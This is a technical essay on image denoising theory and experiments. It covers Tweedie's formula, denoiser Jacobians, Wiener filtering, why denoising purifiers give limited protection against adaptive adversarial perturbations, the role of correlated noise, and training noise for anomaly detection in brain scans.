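A conditional mean need not look like a clean image. Suppose a one-pixel image is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added. If the noisy value is 0.6, white is about three times as likely as black, so the best output, the conditional mean, is about 0.75, a grey that never occurs in the clean data. In photographs, the same averaging blurs fine texture when noise hides the positions of its details.

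### A step towards more probable images

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the conditional mean has a second form. Let q be the density of clean images, G the density of the noise, and p the density of noisy images, so that p(y) = ∫ q(x) G(y − x) dx. Differentiating G brings down a factor (x − y)/σ²:

∇p(y) = ∫ q(x) G(y − x) (x − y)/σ² dx = p(y) × (E[x | y] − y)/σ²

Dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives the Miyasawa-Tweedie formula:

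D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Herbert Robbins credited the formula in 1956 to a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, and Koichi Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. The gradient ∇ log p, which statisticians call the score, points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes denoising as a nudge along the score, scaled by σ². In the one-pixel example, the score at 0.6 is 1.69, so the nudge is 0.09 × 1.69 = 0.15 and the denoised value is again 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75.

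The density in the formula is that of noisy images, a blurred version of the density of clean ones. With heavy noise the blur is wide, and the step leads towards an average of many different pictures. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that for denoising autoencoders the blur stops mattering as the noise shrinks:

D(x) = x + σ² ∇ log q(x) + a remainder that shrinks faster than σ²

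Their theorem assumes squared error, Gaussian noise and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) presents it as an extension of a result that Pascal Vincent published in 2011. Alain and Bengio also showed that for small noise the denoising loss is approximately the average over clean images of

‖D(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂D/∂x‖²

The first term is small if clean images pass through unchanged, and the second is small if the output hardly responds to changes in the input. The best compromise is to respond to changes along the data manifold, where images vary, and to ignore changes across it.

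Alain and Bengio illustrated this with points along a spiral in the plane. They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and noise of standard deviation 0.01, and drew the step D(x) − x as a field of arrows. Near the spiral, the arrows pointed to the closest part of the curve. Halfway between two arms they shrank to zero, because they reverse direction there. Alain and Bengio trained the network several times and chose two of the most visually appealing results, so the picture is favourable. They also show a network whose arrows were wrong away from the spiral, where training points almost never land because the noise is small. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, note that training with larger noise gives useful directions farther out, but blurs the data distribution the network learns.

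### Perturbations unlike the training noise

Each of these results holds for the noise used in training. The conditional mean weights every clean image by how likely the training noise was to turn it into y, so changing the noise changes the average. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives a general formula in which the score equals an average involving the noise distribution's gradient. This formula reduces to the simple difference between output and input only for Gaussian noise.

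An adversarial perturbation δ is far outside what Gaussian training noise produces, even when it is no larger than that noise. On a 784-pixel image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has an L2 length of about 2.8, but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only 0.1. A perturbation of length 2.8 entirely along one direction to which the classifier is sensitive would be a 28-standard-deviation event. The training loss averages over random draws of the noise, so it contains almost no information about how the denoiser handles an image perturbed this way.

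An ordinary denoising network can fail when the amount of noise differs from what it was trained on. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of denoiser on limited ranges of Gaussian noise, and all of them did badly beyond their range. Removing every additive constant from the networks fixed this. If the only nonlinear step is a ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero, such a "bias-free" network satisfies D(αy) = αD(y) for any positive α, so scaling an image and its noise together scales the output by the same factor. Bias-free networks trained on noise with standard deviations up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, worked well at 90. They also coped with uniform noise after training on Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise are independent from pixel to pixel, so these results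 are little evidence of how the networks would handle structured or adversarial perturbations. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) uses a bias-free design throughout a modern U-Net.

### Which perturbations pass through

Let J be the denoiser's Jacobian at y, the matrix whose entries give the change in each output pixel per unit change in each input pixel. For a small perturbation δ,

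D(y + δ) ≈ D(y) + Jδ

so Jδ is the part that survives. In a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the approximation is exact until the perturbation switches some unit on or off.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and J projects onto 100 directions, keeping the components along them and deleting the rest. White noise is independent at every pixel with variance σ², so its expected energy (squared length) is 10,000σ². It also has variance σ² along each of the 100 kept directions, so 100σ², or 1%, survives. A perturbation built entirely from those directions retains all its energy. If both start with length 10, the denoiser shrinks the noise to about length 1 but does not shrink the perturbation.

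The 1% is an average, but a lemma in *Robustness of classifiers* implies that, with a probability of at least 98%, a random perturbation keeps between 0.58% and 1.52% of its energy here. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by drawing many random perturbations to find one that keeps more.

Measures of denoising quality barely reflect a denoiser's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. If the denoiser let through 101 directions instead of 100, the leftover noise would rise by 1% and PSNR would fall by about 0.04 decibels, but an attacker could put an entire perturbation into the extra direction.

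A projection never lengthens a perturbation, but an optimal denoiser can. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, derive its Jacobian for Gaussian noise:

J = Cov[x | y] / σ²

The covariance measures how much the clean images compatible with y differ from one another. In the one-pixel example with y = 0.6, the variance of the clean value is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, so J is 0.19 / 0.09, or about 2.1. A small change to the noisy pixel therefore changes the output by about twice as much. At y = 0.5, where black and white are equally likely, the factor is 2.8. Because it minimises the average error, even a well-trained denoiser can amplify a perturbation when two quite different clean images are about equally likely.

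### Measured Jacobians

Mohan and colleagues computed J for bias-free networks at ten natural images of 40 × 40 pixels, or 1,600 dimensions. With noise of standard deviation 50, most singular values of J, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, were close to zero. J mapped each remaining direction roughly to itself, so it acted approximately as a projection, as in the worked example. The directions it kept looked like features of the image, and those it removed had no visible structure.

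The effective dimension is the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the surviving white-noise energy divided by σ². It fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. The subspace that the denoiser preserved contained nearly all of the clean image at every noise level tested, and the larger subspaces for light noise contained most of the smaller ones for heavy noise.

By the 1/σ rule, a network keeps about five times as many directions at a noise standard deviation of 10 as at 50. Adversarial perturbations are usually small, so a perturbed image with no other noise looks almost clean, and a denoiser that adapts to the noise level will delete relatively little from it. Defenders could add random noise to make the denoiser delete more, but the image would lose detail.

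Keeping the weights secret may also give less protection than expected. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate sets of 100,000 face images and used each to generate images from the same starting noise. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that both networks had learned almost the same denoising function. If so, a copy that a grey-box attacker trains on similar data would preserve nearly the same directions as the original.

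### The same calculation by frequency

The Wiener filter, the classical linear denoiser, shows which patterns tend to survive. Take one spatial frequency and let S be the power of clean images there and N the power of the noise. If the filter multiplies that component by a gain a, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)² S + a² N

where the first term is lost image and the second is remaining noise. The minimum lies at

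a = S / (S + N)

*Spectral Analysis of Diffusion Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025) states the theorem that if the clean data are Gaussian, no denoiser has a lower squared error than the Wiener filter. The filter shrinks each principal component separately. For stationary images those components are waves, so each frequency has its own gain. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the noise variance as a threshold, with components whose variance is well above it kept and those well below it removed.

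Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the share that passes is a²:

| Signal power / noise power | Gain | Share of a perturbation's energy that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.8% |

Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so the gain is high there. Suppose power falls with the square of frequency and the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 for a broad ripple. For a ripple ten times finer, the ratio is 1 and only a quarter of the energy passes. White noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, loses most of its energy, while a smooth blotch or a wide band passes almost unchanged.

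Training a linear filter on smooth noise would not solve this. If the noise power at low frequencies rises to equal the signal power, the filter's gain there drops to one half. The filter then removes three quarters of a blotch's energy but also halves the contrast of the image's own broad shapes. A nonlinear network can do better only if the noise differs from images in some way other than its power at each frequency, as perfectly regular stripes do.

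The Wiener filter treats every part of the image alike, whereas trained networks adapt to the image's content. Mohan and colleagues found that theirs averaged over uniform regions without blurring across edges. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that a U-Net trained on faces kept patterns that ripple along contours and across smooth regions, and that it suppressed finer ripples more strongly. They call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Like the Wiener filter, the network preserves slow variation better than fast variation, but it also lets through perturbations that follow the contours of the particular picture.

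The architecture contributes to this preference. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every face, the trained network did much worse, although the best possible denoiser would have done just as well as before by undoing the shuffle. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence of harmonic patterns in convolutional U-Nets but not in transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

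### Worst-case and random perturbations

A small remainder can change a classifier's score more than a large one, so the energy that survives the purifier does not determine a perturbation's effect. If g is the gradient of the classifier's score and J is the purifier's Jacobian, a perturbation δ shifts the score after purification by about g · Jδ.

The table lists the shift each perturbation causes, as a fraction of the largest shift possible without a purifier. All perturbations have the same L2 length, and the purifier is the earlier one that keeps 100 of 10,000 directions. The purifier has two columns because the shift depends on how the classifier's gradient lies relative to the kept directions.

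| Perturbation | No purifier | Gradient unrelated to the kept directions | Gradient within the kept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (typical shift) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Unaware attack | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Adaptive attack | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the purifier weakens the unaware attack a hundredfold because most of the perturbation lies in directions the purifier deletes. An adaptive attacker uses only directions the purifier keeps, so the purifier weakens that attack only tenfold. Testing with an unaware attacker would therefore overstate the purifier's protection tenfold. In the last column, the classifier relies entirely on features the purifier preserves, so the purifier gives no protection.

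The strongest attack shifts the score 100 times as far as random noise typically does, with or without the purifier. This factor is again the square root of the number of pixels. A linear purifier cannot change it, because a linear purifier followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier.

*Robustness of classifiers* extends the square-root rule from affine classifiers to nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. In d dimensions, a random perturbation has only about 1/√d of its length in the direction of the nearest boundary, so it must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary. For an attacker confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m). The proof requires the boundary's curvature, multiplied by its distance from the image, to be below roughly 0.2 × m/d.

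The rule held closely in four image classifiers, from a small network for digits to two large ones for ImageNet. For subspaces with one hundredth of the image's dimensions, the rule predicts a factor of 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11. The purifier weakens the adaptive attack in the middle column by the same factor of ten.

The directions a real denoiser keeps are not random, though. They contain the image's features, and a good classifier presumably depends on many of those, so the protection against an adaptive attacker is likely to be less than tenfold. *Robustness of classifiers* also demonstrates an attack within a subspace that is not fully random. Its directions were shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the image had about 228 times as many dimensions as the subspace. An invisible combination of these words still changed the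 classifier's answer.

### The manifold argument

Defenders usually justify purifiers geometrically. Natural images lie close to a thin manifold, an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it, and a denoiser brings the image back to where the classifier works well. The argument depends on three premises: that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, that the denoiser returns them to it, and that the returned images fall in the right class.

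### Whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

There is good evidence that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with an exactly known manifold by applying shifts, rotations and other transformations to letters from 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3 and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They found the same on handwritten characters, where they roughly approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) also reports perpendicular perturbations on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

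Almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface, so a right angle between an attack and the image manifold is less remarkable than it sounds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. A random perturbation would have, on average, only 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of its energy along such a manifold. Stutz and colleagues' result shows that attacks don't concentrate on the manifold, but it doesn't explain why they succeed.

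*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers the explanation that training fixes the classifier's behaviour on the manifold but leaves very many directions off it in which the classifier can be wrong. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much room for error this leaves. They started from random noise images and adjusted each until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The adjusted images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Much of that variety probably comes from the random starting points, but the result still means that almost any noise image can be adjusted until the classifier confidently assigns it to any chosen class. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional confident regions were more robust.

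### Whether the denoiser returns to the manifold

Denoisers only approximate a projection onto the manifold, because the conditional mean is an average and can fall between clean images. For example, it can make a pixel grey that is never grey in the data. If the noise is much smaller than the manifold's radius of curvature, the manifold is almost flat at that scale, and the optimal denoiser approximately projects onto the directions in which images vary. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether a trained network does this, using pictures of disks that differed only in horizontal and vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. The ideal denoiser for these pictures keeps exactly five directions. The network kept those five, but also kept ripples along the disk's edge and in the background, and the number of extra directions grew as the noise became weaker. A perturbation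 along those ripples moves an image off the manifold, but the denoiser does not remove it.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purifiers made from diffusion models moved adversarial CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean originals, increasing the L2 distance from about 1.1 to between 2.8 and 3.6, depending on the method. When they held the purifier's internal randomness fixed, however, purification shrank a cloud of images around a clean one from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. It reduced perturbations across the manifold but left those along it largely intact. The increase in distance may not occur with an ordinary autoencoder, which adds no noise of its own. The Jacobian measures the same shrinkage, which can help a classifier even if the cloud does not end up at the original image.

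Lamb and colleagues addressed this difficulty by placing denoising autoencoders between the classifier's hidden layers, where they expected the manifold to be flatter and easier to return to. Against the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.8% with an autoencoder in the hidden layers and 79.8% with one at the input. Training the classifier on adversarial images without an autoencoder gave 79.3%. These results fit their expectation, but the differences are small and the attack takes only one step.

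### Whether it returns to the right class

Stutz and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this premise is true. Their search for the nearest point on the known manifold kept the letter and font fixed, so it could not have ended at a different letter.

Simple geometry suggests that an exact projection would usually find the right class. Let x be the clean image and b any image of another class. The perturbed image x + δ is closer to b than to x only if

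δ · (b − x) > ½ ‖b − x‖²

The perturbation must therefore move x more than halfway to b, measured along the straight line between the two images. A perturbation perpendicular to that line never meets this condition, however large it is. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and x and b differ by more than 2ε at every pixel where they differ at all, no allowed perturbation meets it. For purely black and white digits, this holds for every ε below 0.5. For photographs, ε is commonly 8/255, and images of different classes normally differ by much more than 16/255 over large areas.

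The weakness is that the denoiser averages over plausible clean images instead of finding the nearest one. It also keeps changes in some directions that finding the nearest clean image would remove, and it can amplify changes where two alternatives are about equally plausible. In Alain and Bengio's spiral, for example, a small push to a point halfway between two arms determines which arm the output moves towards.

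### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Even a perfect projection does not change an image that already lies on the manifold, and a classifier can still misclassify such an image. Stutz and colleagues searched for misclassified images on the manifold by changing the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. The resulting changes looked like meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the image more. On real datasets, the generator only approximated the manifold, so some of the images may have lain slightly off it.

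Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial examples on the image manifold are ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar but valid images. In their experiments, more training data reduced the test error and the success of attacks restricted to the manifold, but had little effect on attacks without that restriction. On this view, a purifier removes the perturbations it can, and a better classifier handles the rest.

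*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies a classifier that distinguishes points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Even when the test error was below one in 10 million, a search confined to the spheres found errors close to typical points, so a classifier might need to be even more accurate to avoid them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats results of this kind as a warning about high-dimensional geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

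How one defines the manifold also matters. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated it by a linear subspace and found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks within the subspace succeeded more often than attacks outside it. This appears to contradict Stutz and colleagues, but a linear subspace large enough to hold a curved manifold also contains many points that are not natural images. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) avoids a sharp boundary by ranking directions by how much the data vary along them, and the Wiener filter uses the same variance to determine what it keeps. A perturbation survives a purifier if the purifier's Jacobian preserves it, whether or not the result is a natural image.

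## Denoising experiments with random and with spatially structured noise

In theory, a denoiser trained on white noise should remove most of that noise but let smooth patterns through. Experiments with non-adversarial noise are consistent with this, and they also show that a network can learn to remove smooth patterns if its training noise contains them.

### Early results on random noise

*Noise2Void* (Krull, Buchholz and Jug, 2018) credits a 2008 paper by Jain and Seung with the first use of convolutional networks for denoising. Jain and Seung trained their networks on pairs of noisy and clean images, which is still the usual method. In 2016 Gondara found that small convolutional denoising autoencoders could clean medical images after training on small datasets.

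Two much deeper networks appeared the same year. Mao and colleagues built RED-Net, a convolutional encoder-decoder with symmetric skip connections. Zhang and colleagues built DnCNN, which has no pooling and predicts the noise at each pixel. Subtracting this prediction from the input gives the denoised image. Each network could handle several noise levels with a single set of weights.

Researchers usually compare such networks with BM3D, a method from 2007 that needs no training. Natural images tend to contain many similar patches, which BM3D collects from across the image into groups and filters jointly. The user has to supply the noise level. *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018) points out that BM3D does best on repeated patterns and flat areas, but does worse than a DnCNN-type network on detailed images with few repeats, where it finds no good matches.

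On white noise, a plain convolutional autoencoder can be only slightly better than BM3D. In *Noise2Inpaint*, Yaman, Hosseini and Akçakaya (2020) trained a shallow U-Net on 400 greyscale photographs and tested it on BSD68, a standard set of 68 different photographs. They trained one network for each noise level and another on a mixture of levels. The table gives PSNR in decibels for each noise standard deviation σ, measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The values for the noisy image follow from σ alone.

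| σ | Noisy image | BM3D | U-Net trained at this σ | U-Net trained on σ from 0 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24.6 | 31.09 | 31.23 | 30.85 |
| 25 | 20.2 | 28.59 | 28.75 | 28.49 |
| 50 | 14.2 | 25.68 | 25.75 | 25.56 |

At σ = 25, both BM3D and the specialised U-Net cut the squared error by about 86%, and the U-Net's remaining error is less than 4% below BM3D's. The network trained on the mixture does slightly worse than BM3D, which had the advantage of being given the noise level.

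Lee, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Image Denoising with Frequency Domain Knowledge*, reran the two deeper networks on colour photographs. At σ = 25, RED-Net reached 30.68 decibels, DnCNN 30.85, and the colour version of BM3D 30.91. At σ = 50, RED-Net was about one decibel behind BM3D. Lee and colleagues trained the networks on only part of a collection of 800 images, so these figures may understate how well the original versions perform.

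A higher PSNR doesn't always mean a better image. In *Noisier2Noise*, Moran, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) found settings in which their denoiser's PSNR rose while its images became too smooth and lost fine detail, probably because squared error rewards averaging.

### The level reached in 2025 and 2026

The NTIRE workshop on image restoration runs a denoising competition with Gaussian noise at σ = 50 and no limit on model size. The test set has 200 photographs from the DIV2K and LSDIR collections. In 2025 the winning team, from Samsung, reached 31.20 decibels and the second team reached 29.95 (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *The Tenth NTIRE 2025 Image Denoising Challenge Report*). In 2026 the best result was 29.90 (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026, *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026*). These scores correspond to a typical error of 7 to 8 grey levels per pixel, down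 from 50 in the noisy image.

Apart from the 2025 winner, the best results have hardly changed since 2023. Sun and colleagues report that the winner scored 1.24 decibels higher than the best 2023 entry, which must therefore have scored about 29.96 decibels. The winning Samsung team first trained its network on 2 million images of its own, and the three stages of training took about 720 hours. The network combined a transformer with a convolutional network, but so did those of the second and third teams, so this general design can't explain the lead. The extra data is the most obvious difference, although the competition did not test its effect separately.

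The top four teams in the 2026 competition used different networks but finished within 0.03 decibels of one another. One used an existing transformer, Restormer, and more than 140,000 training images, and another added local averaging at several scales to a transformer. Good designs now perform almost identically on white noise at a known level. All four teams trained on the same kind of noise as in the test, so the results don't show how their networks perform on other kinds.

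### The same amount of noise, but correlated

Simple averaging shows why correlation makes noise harder to remove. Suppose a denoiser replaces a pixel in a flat area by the mean of n pixels, each with noise of variance σ², and every pair of them has correlation ρ. The variance of the noise that remains is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging a 3 × 3 patch of independent noise (ρ = 0) reduces the standard deviation to a third of its original value. With ρ = 0.5, it falls only to about three quarters. As ρ approaches 1, the noise shifts all the pixels in the same direction, so averaging them removes almost none of it.

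Webber and Reader (2025), in *Distributional Consistency Loss*, ran an experiment that changes the correlation and nothing else. They started with white noise of standard deviation 75 on the 0 to 255 scale, blurred it with a Gaussian of width τ pixels, and rescaled it to the original standard deviation. Two pixels at distance d then have a correlation of about

exp(−d² / 4τ²)

At the largest width, τ = 2.5, the correlation is 0.96 for neighbouring pixels and 0.37 for pixels five apart.

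The experiments removed noise with the deep image prior, which fits an untrained convolutional network to a single noisy picture. They compared the usual squared error with a new loss that measures how well the differences between output and input, taken together, match the expected noise. As τ rose from 0 to 2.5, making the noise more spatially correlated, the best PSNR reached during fitting fell at a similar rate with both losses, and much of the new loss's advantage disappeared. The amount of noise stayed the same, so the correlation caused the decline.

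This experiment involves no training noise, so it tests only the architecture. The architecture fits slowly varying patterns first, including blurred noise. The reported values are also optimistic, because Webber and Reader chose the best point in the fitting by using the clean image, which a user denoising a photograph would not have.

### Noise in real photographs

The noise in a photograph differs from white Gaussian noise in at least two ways. Light arrives as individual photons, so the noise is stronger in bright areas. Noise also spreads between neighbouring pixels, because each sensor pixel records only one colour and the camera estimates the other two from the pixels around it.

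In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) introduced a benchmark, the Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND), and used it to measure how well existing denoisers remove this noise. They photographed 50 scenes with four cameras, one of them in a smartphone. For each scene they took a noisy picture at high sensitivity and a nearly noise-free one at the lowest sensitivity with a correspondingly longer exposure. They corrected the second picture for small camera shifts and changes in lighting. In simulations, the corrected picture matched the true image at 53.7 decibels, which is accurate enough to judge any of the denoisers they tested.

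Two of the denoisers, MLP and TNRD, were networks trained on white Gaussian noise. MLP is fully connected, and TNRD applies learned filters in a series of steps. Neither is a convolutional autoencoder, and Plötz and Roth did not test DnCNN. They ran each method on the raw sensor data, on raw data after a transform that makes the noise roughly Gaussian and equally strong at all brightness levels, and on the finished colour photograph. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

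| Denoised | Compared as | Noisy image | BM3D | MLP | TNRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 39.39 | 46.63 | 42.70 | 44.98 |
| Raw, transformed | Raw | 39.39 | 47.14 | 45.70 | 45.69 |
| Raw | Finished photograph | 29.98 | 37.86 | 33.74 | 35.69 |
| Raw, transformed | Finished photograph | 29.98 | 37.95 | 36.83 | 36.22 |
| Finished photograph | Finished photograph | 29.98 | 34.61 | 34.14 | 29.92 |

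BM3D beat both networks in every row, although earlier tests on synthetic noise had suggested that newer methods were better. However, K-SVD, a classical method that builds each patch from a few learned patterns, outscored BM3D on finished photographs, with 36.55.

On finished photographs, TNRD's output was slightly worse than the noisy input. The same network scored about six decibels higher on the same pictures when it denoised the raw data before the camera processing. BM3D, which also assumes white noise, did about three decibels worse when applied after processing instead of before. Plötz and Roth attribute the generally poor results on finished photographs to correlated noise, but processing also changes how the strength of the noise varies with brightness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

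The transform raised MLP's score on raw data by three decibels without any change to the network, which shows how much the match between training noise and real noise can matter. Also, no version of MLP had been trained for noise below σ = 10, whereas the noise in these photographs averaged only about 2.7, so the network probably removed detail as well as noise.

TNRD did not have this problem, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions to cover the range of noise levels in the photographs. Even after the transform, it was about 1.5 decibels behind BM3D, so training on the wrong noise may not explain the whole difference.

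Other tests with real noise mostly support the finding that results on synthetic noise are a poor guide to performance on real noise. On *RENOIR* (2014), an earlier collection of low-light photographs, BM3D and several learned denoisers also ranked differently than in tests on small synthetic images. Plötz and Roth criticise that collection for misaligned pairs and uncorrected changes in lighting. *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017) introduced a convolutional network that beat BM3D on DND after training only on synthetic noise. BM3D came second, ahead of the other learned methods in that comparison.

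The RED-Net architecture was 0.23 decibels behind BM3D on white noise at σ = 25, but training on a camera's own noise can reverse the ranking. Later researchers could train on SIDD, which *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Real Image Denoising* (2020) describes as thousands of noisy smartphone pictures with estimated clean versions. On SIDD, Lee and colleagues report 38.02 decibels for RED-Net trained on noisy and clean pairs, and 28.32 for BM3D.

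The ten-decibel lead is partly because nobody adapted BM3D to smartphone noise. Training on the right noise doesn't always bring such a large gain. For low-dose X-ray scans, Lee and colleagues report 29.39 decibels for RED-CNN, a similar network trained on matched pairs, and 29.16 for BM3D.

### Training without clean images

Clean versions of noisy images are often unavailable, particularly in microscopy and medicine. Krull and colleagues describe an earlier method, Noise2Noise, that trains on two noisy pictures of the same scene. The network receives y = x + n and tries to predict y′ = x + n′. With squared error its best output is the conditional mean

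E[x + n′ | y] = E[x | y] + E[n′ | y] = E[x | y]

The last term vanishes if the second picture's noise averages to zero and is independent of the first picture's noise. The network therefore learns the same function as it would from clean targets. The noise may still be correlated across pixels within each picture.

Noise2Void, by Krull and colleagues, trains a network on single noisy images and hides some pixels so that the network can't simply copy its input. It picks pixels at random in a 64 × 64 patch and replaces each with the value of another pixel nearby. The network then predicts the original noisy values, and the loss counts only the replaced pixels. This is called blind-spot training because the network must predict each of these pixels without seeing its value.

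For a hidden pixel i, the best prediction under squared error is

E[xᵢ + nᵢ | surroundings] = E[xᵢ | surroundings] + E[nᵢ | surroundings]

If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and averages to zero, the second term is zero and the network predicts the clean value. If the noise is correlated, the surrounding pixels also contain information about the noise nᵢ, and the network lowers its loss by using it to predict part of the noise too.

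If a flat area has true value c and the noise at neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction for a hidden pixel from one neighbour with noise nⱼ is c + 0.9nⱼ. The output keeps 81% of the noise energy, although a flat area contains no detail to protect. Using more neighbours makes this worse because the network can then predict the noise more accurately.

Moran and colleagues rule out blind-spot training for spatially correlated noise for this reason, as does *Suppression of Correlated Noise with Similarity-based Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2020). The latter instead builds training pairs from similar parts of the noisy image, and reports that this reduces correlated noise in several applications. This probably works because similar parts can be far enough apart for their noise to be nearly independent.

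Blind-spot training reduces denoising quality even on white noise. Krull and colleagues call the loss moderate, but in comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Moran and colleagues, Noise2Void scored between one and six decibels below BM3D. Moran and colleagues trained Noise2Void on a small dataset and caution that more data might help.

Their own method, Noisier2Noise, needs only single noisy images but requires a known noise distribution. They add a second sample m of the same kind of noise to a noisy image y = x + n, and train a network to predict y from z = x + n + m. The network can't tell n from m, so it attributes half of the total noise to each:

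E[y | z] = ½ (z + E[x | z])

Doubling the output and subtracting the input therefore gives the estimate of the clean image:

E[x | z] = 2 E[y | z] − z

The argument doesn't require the noise to be independent between pixels. To test it on smooth noise, Moran and colleagues blurred white noise with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 10 pixels. In the example they show, the trained network removed the blotchy noise from a picture of sailing boats and preserved the fine detail of the sails and water. It did not recover the texture of the clouds, which varied at about the same scale as the noise. The Wiener filter also has difficulty in this case. Moran and colleagues give no PSNR for this test, so it is only an illustration, but it shows a convolutional network removing spatially correlated noise that blind-spot training would have taught it to keep.

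### Brain scans and three kinds of training noise

In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) tested how training noise affects a denoising autoencoder's ability to find tumours and other lesions without being trained on examples of them. They trained the network to remove artificial noise from scans without lesions, then gave it scans with lesions and no added noise. If the network replaces a lesion with something that looks like healthy tissue, the difference between input and output shows where the lesion is.

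The network was a U-Net with skip connections and three levels of downsampling. The magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans came from 1,251 patients with brain tumours, with 938 patients used for training and 251 for testing. Kascenas and colleagues trained only on slices without visible tumour, which they treated as healthy. Each slice had 128 × 128 pixels and combined four types of MRI image. For computed tomography (CT), they trained a three-dimensional version of the network on 804 scans and tested it on 114 others. Most of the test scans showed bleeding, some showed tissue damaged by a lack of blood, and four showed tumours.

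They compared three kinds of noise:

- Gaussian noise is independent at every pixel.
- Simplex noise is a smooth random pattern that combines several scales. It is related to Perlin noise, which attackers have used to fool classifiers.
- Coarse noise consists of blotches of roughly one scale.

To make coarse noise for an MRI slice, they drew independent Gaussian values on a 16 × 16 grid and enlarged it to 128 × 128 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the four nearest values. This placed the original values eight pixels apart, or about 13 millimetres in the brain. They then shifted the pattern by a random amount so that the peaks did not always fall in the same places. For CT they did the same in three dimensions, starting from a 16 × 16 × 16 grid.

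To score the results, they ranked all pixels by the difference between input and output. For any cut-off, precision is the share of selected pixels that belong to a lesion, and recall is the share of lesion pixels selected. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the proportion of lesion pixels in the data for a random one. The table gives the mean area over three training runs.

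| Training noise | MRI | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.325 | 0.233 |
| Simplex | 0.723 | 0.611 |
| Coarse | 0.833 | 0.693 |

Coarse noise multiplied the score by about two and a half on MRI and tripled it on CT. These gains were far larger than the differences between training runs.

A likely explanation is that a network can remove Gaussian noise by comparing each pixel with its close neighbours. A lesion covers many pixels and varies smoothly, so it doesn't look like noise at that scale and the network copies it. Coarse noise also varies smoothly, so to remove it the network has to determine whether a bright or dark patch is normal at that position in a healthy brain.

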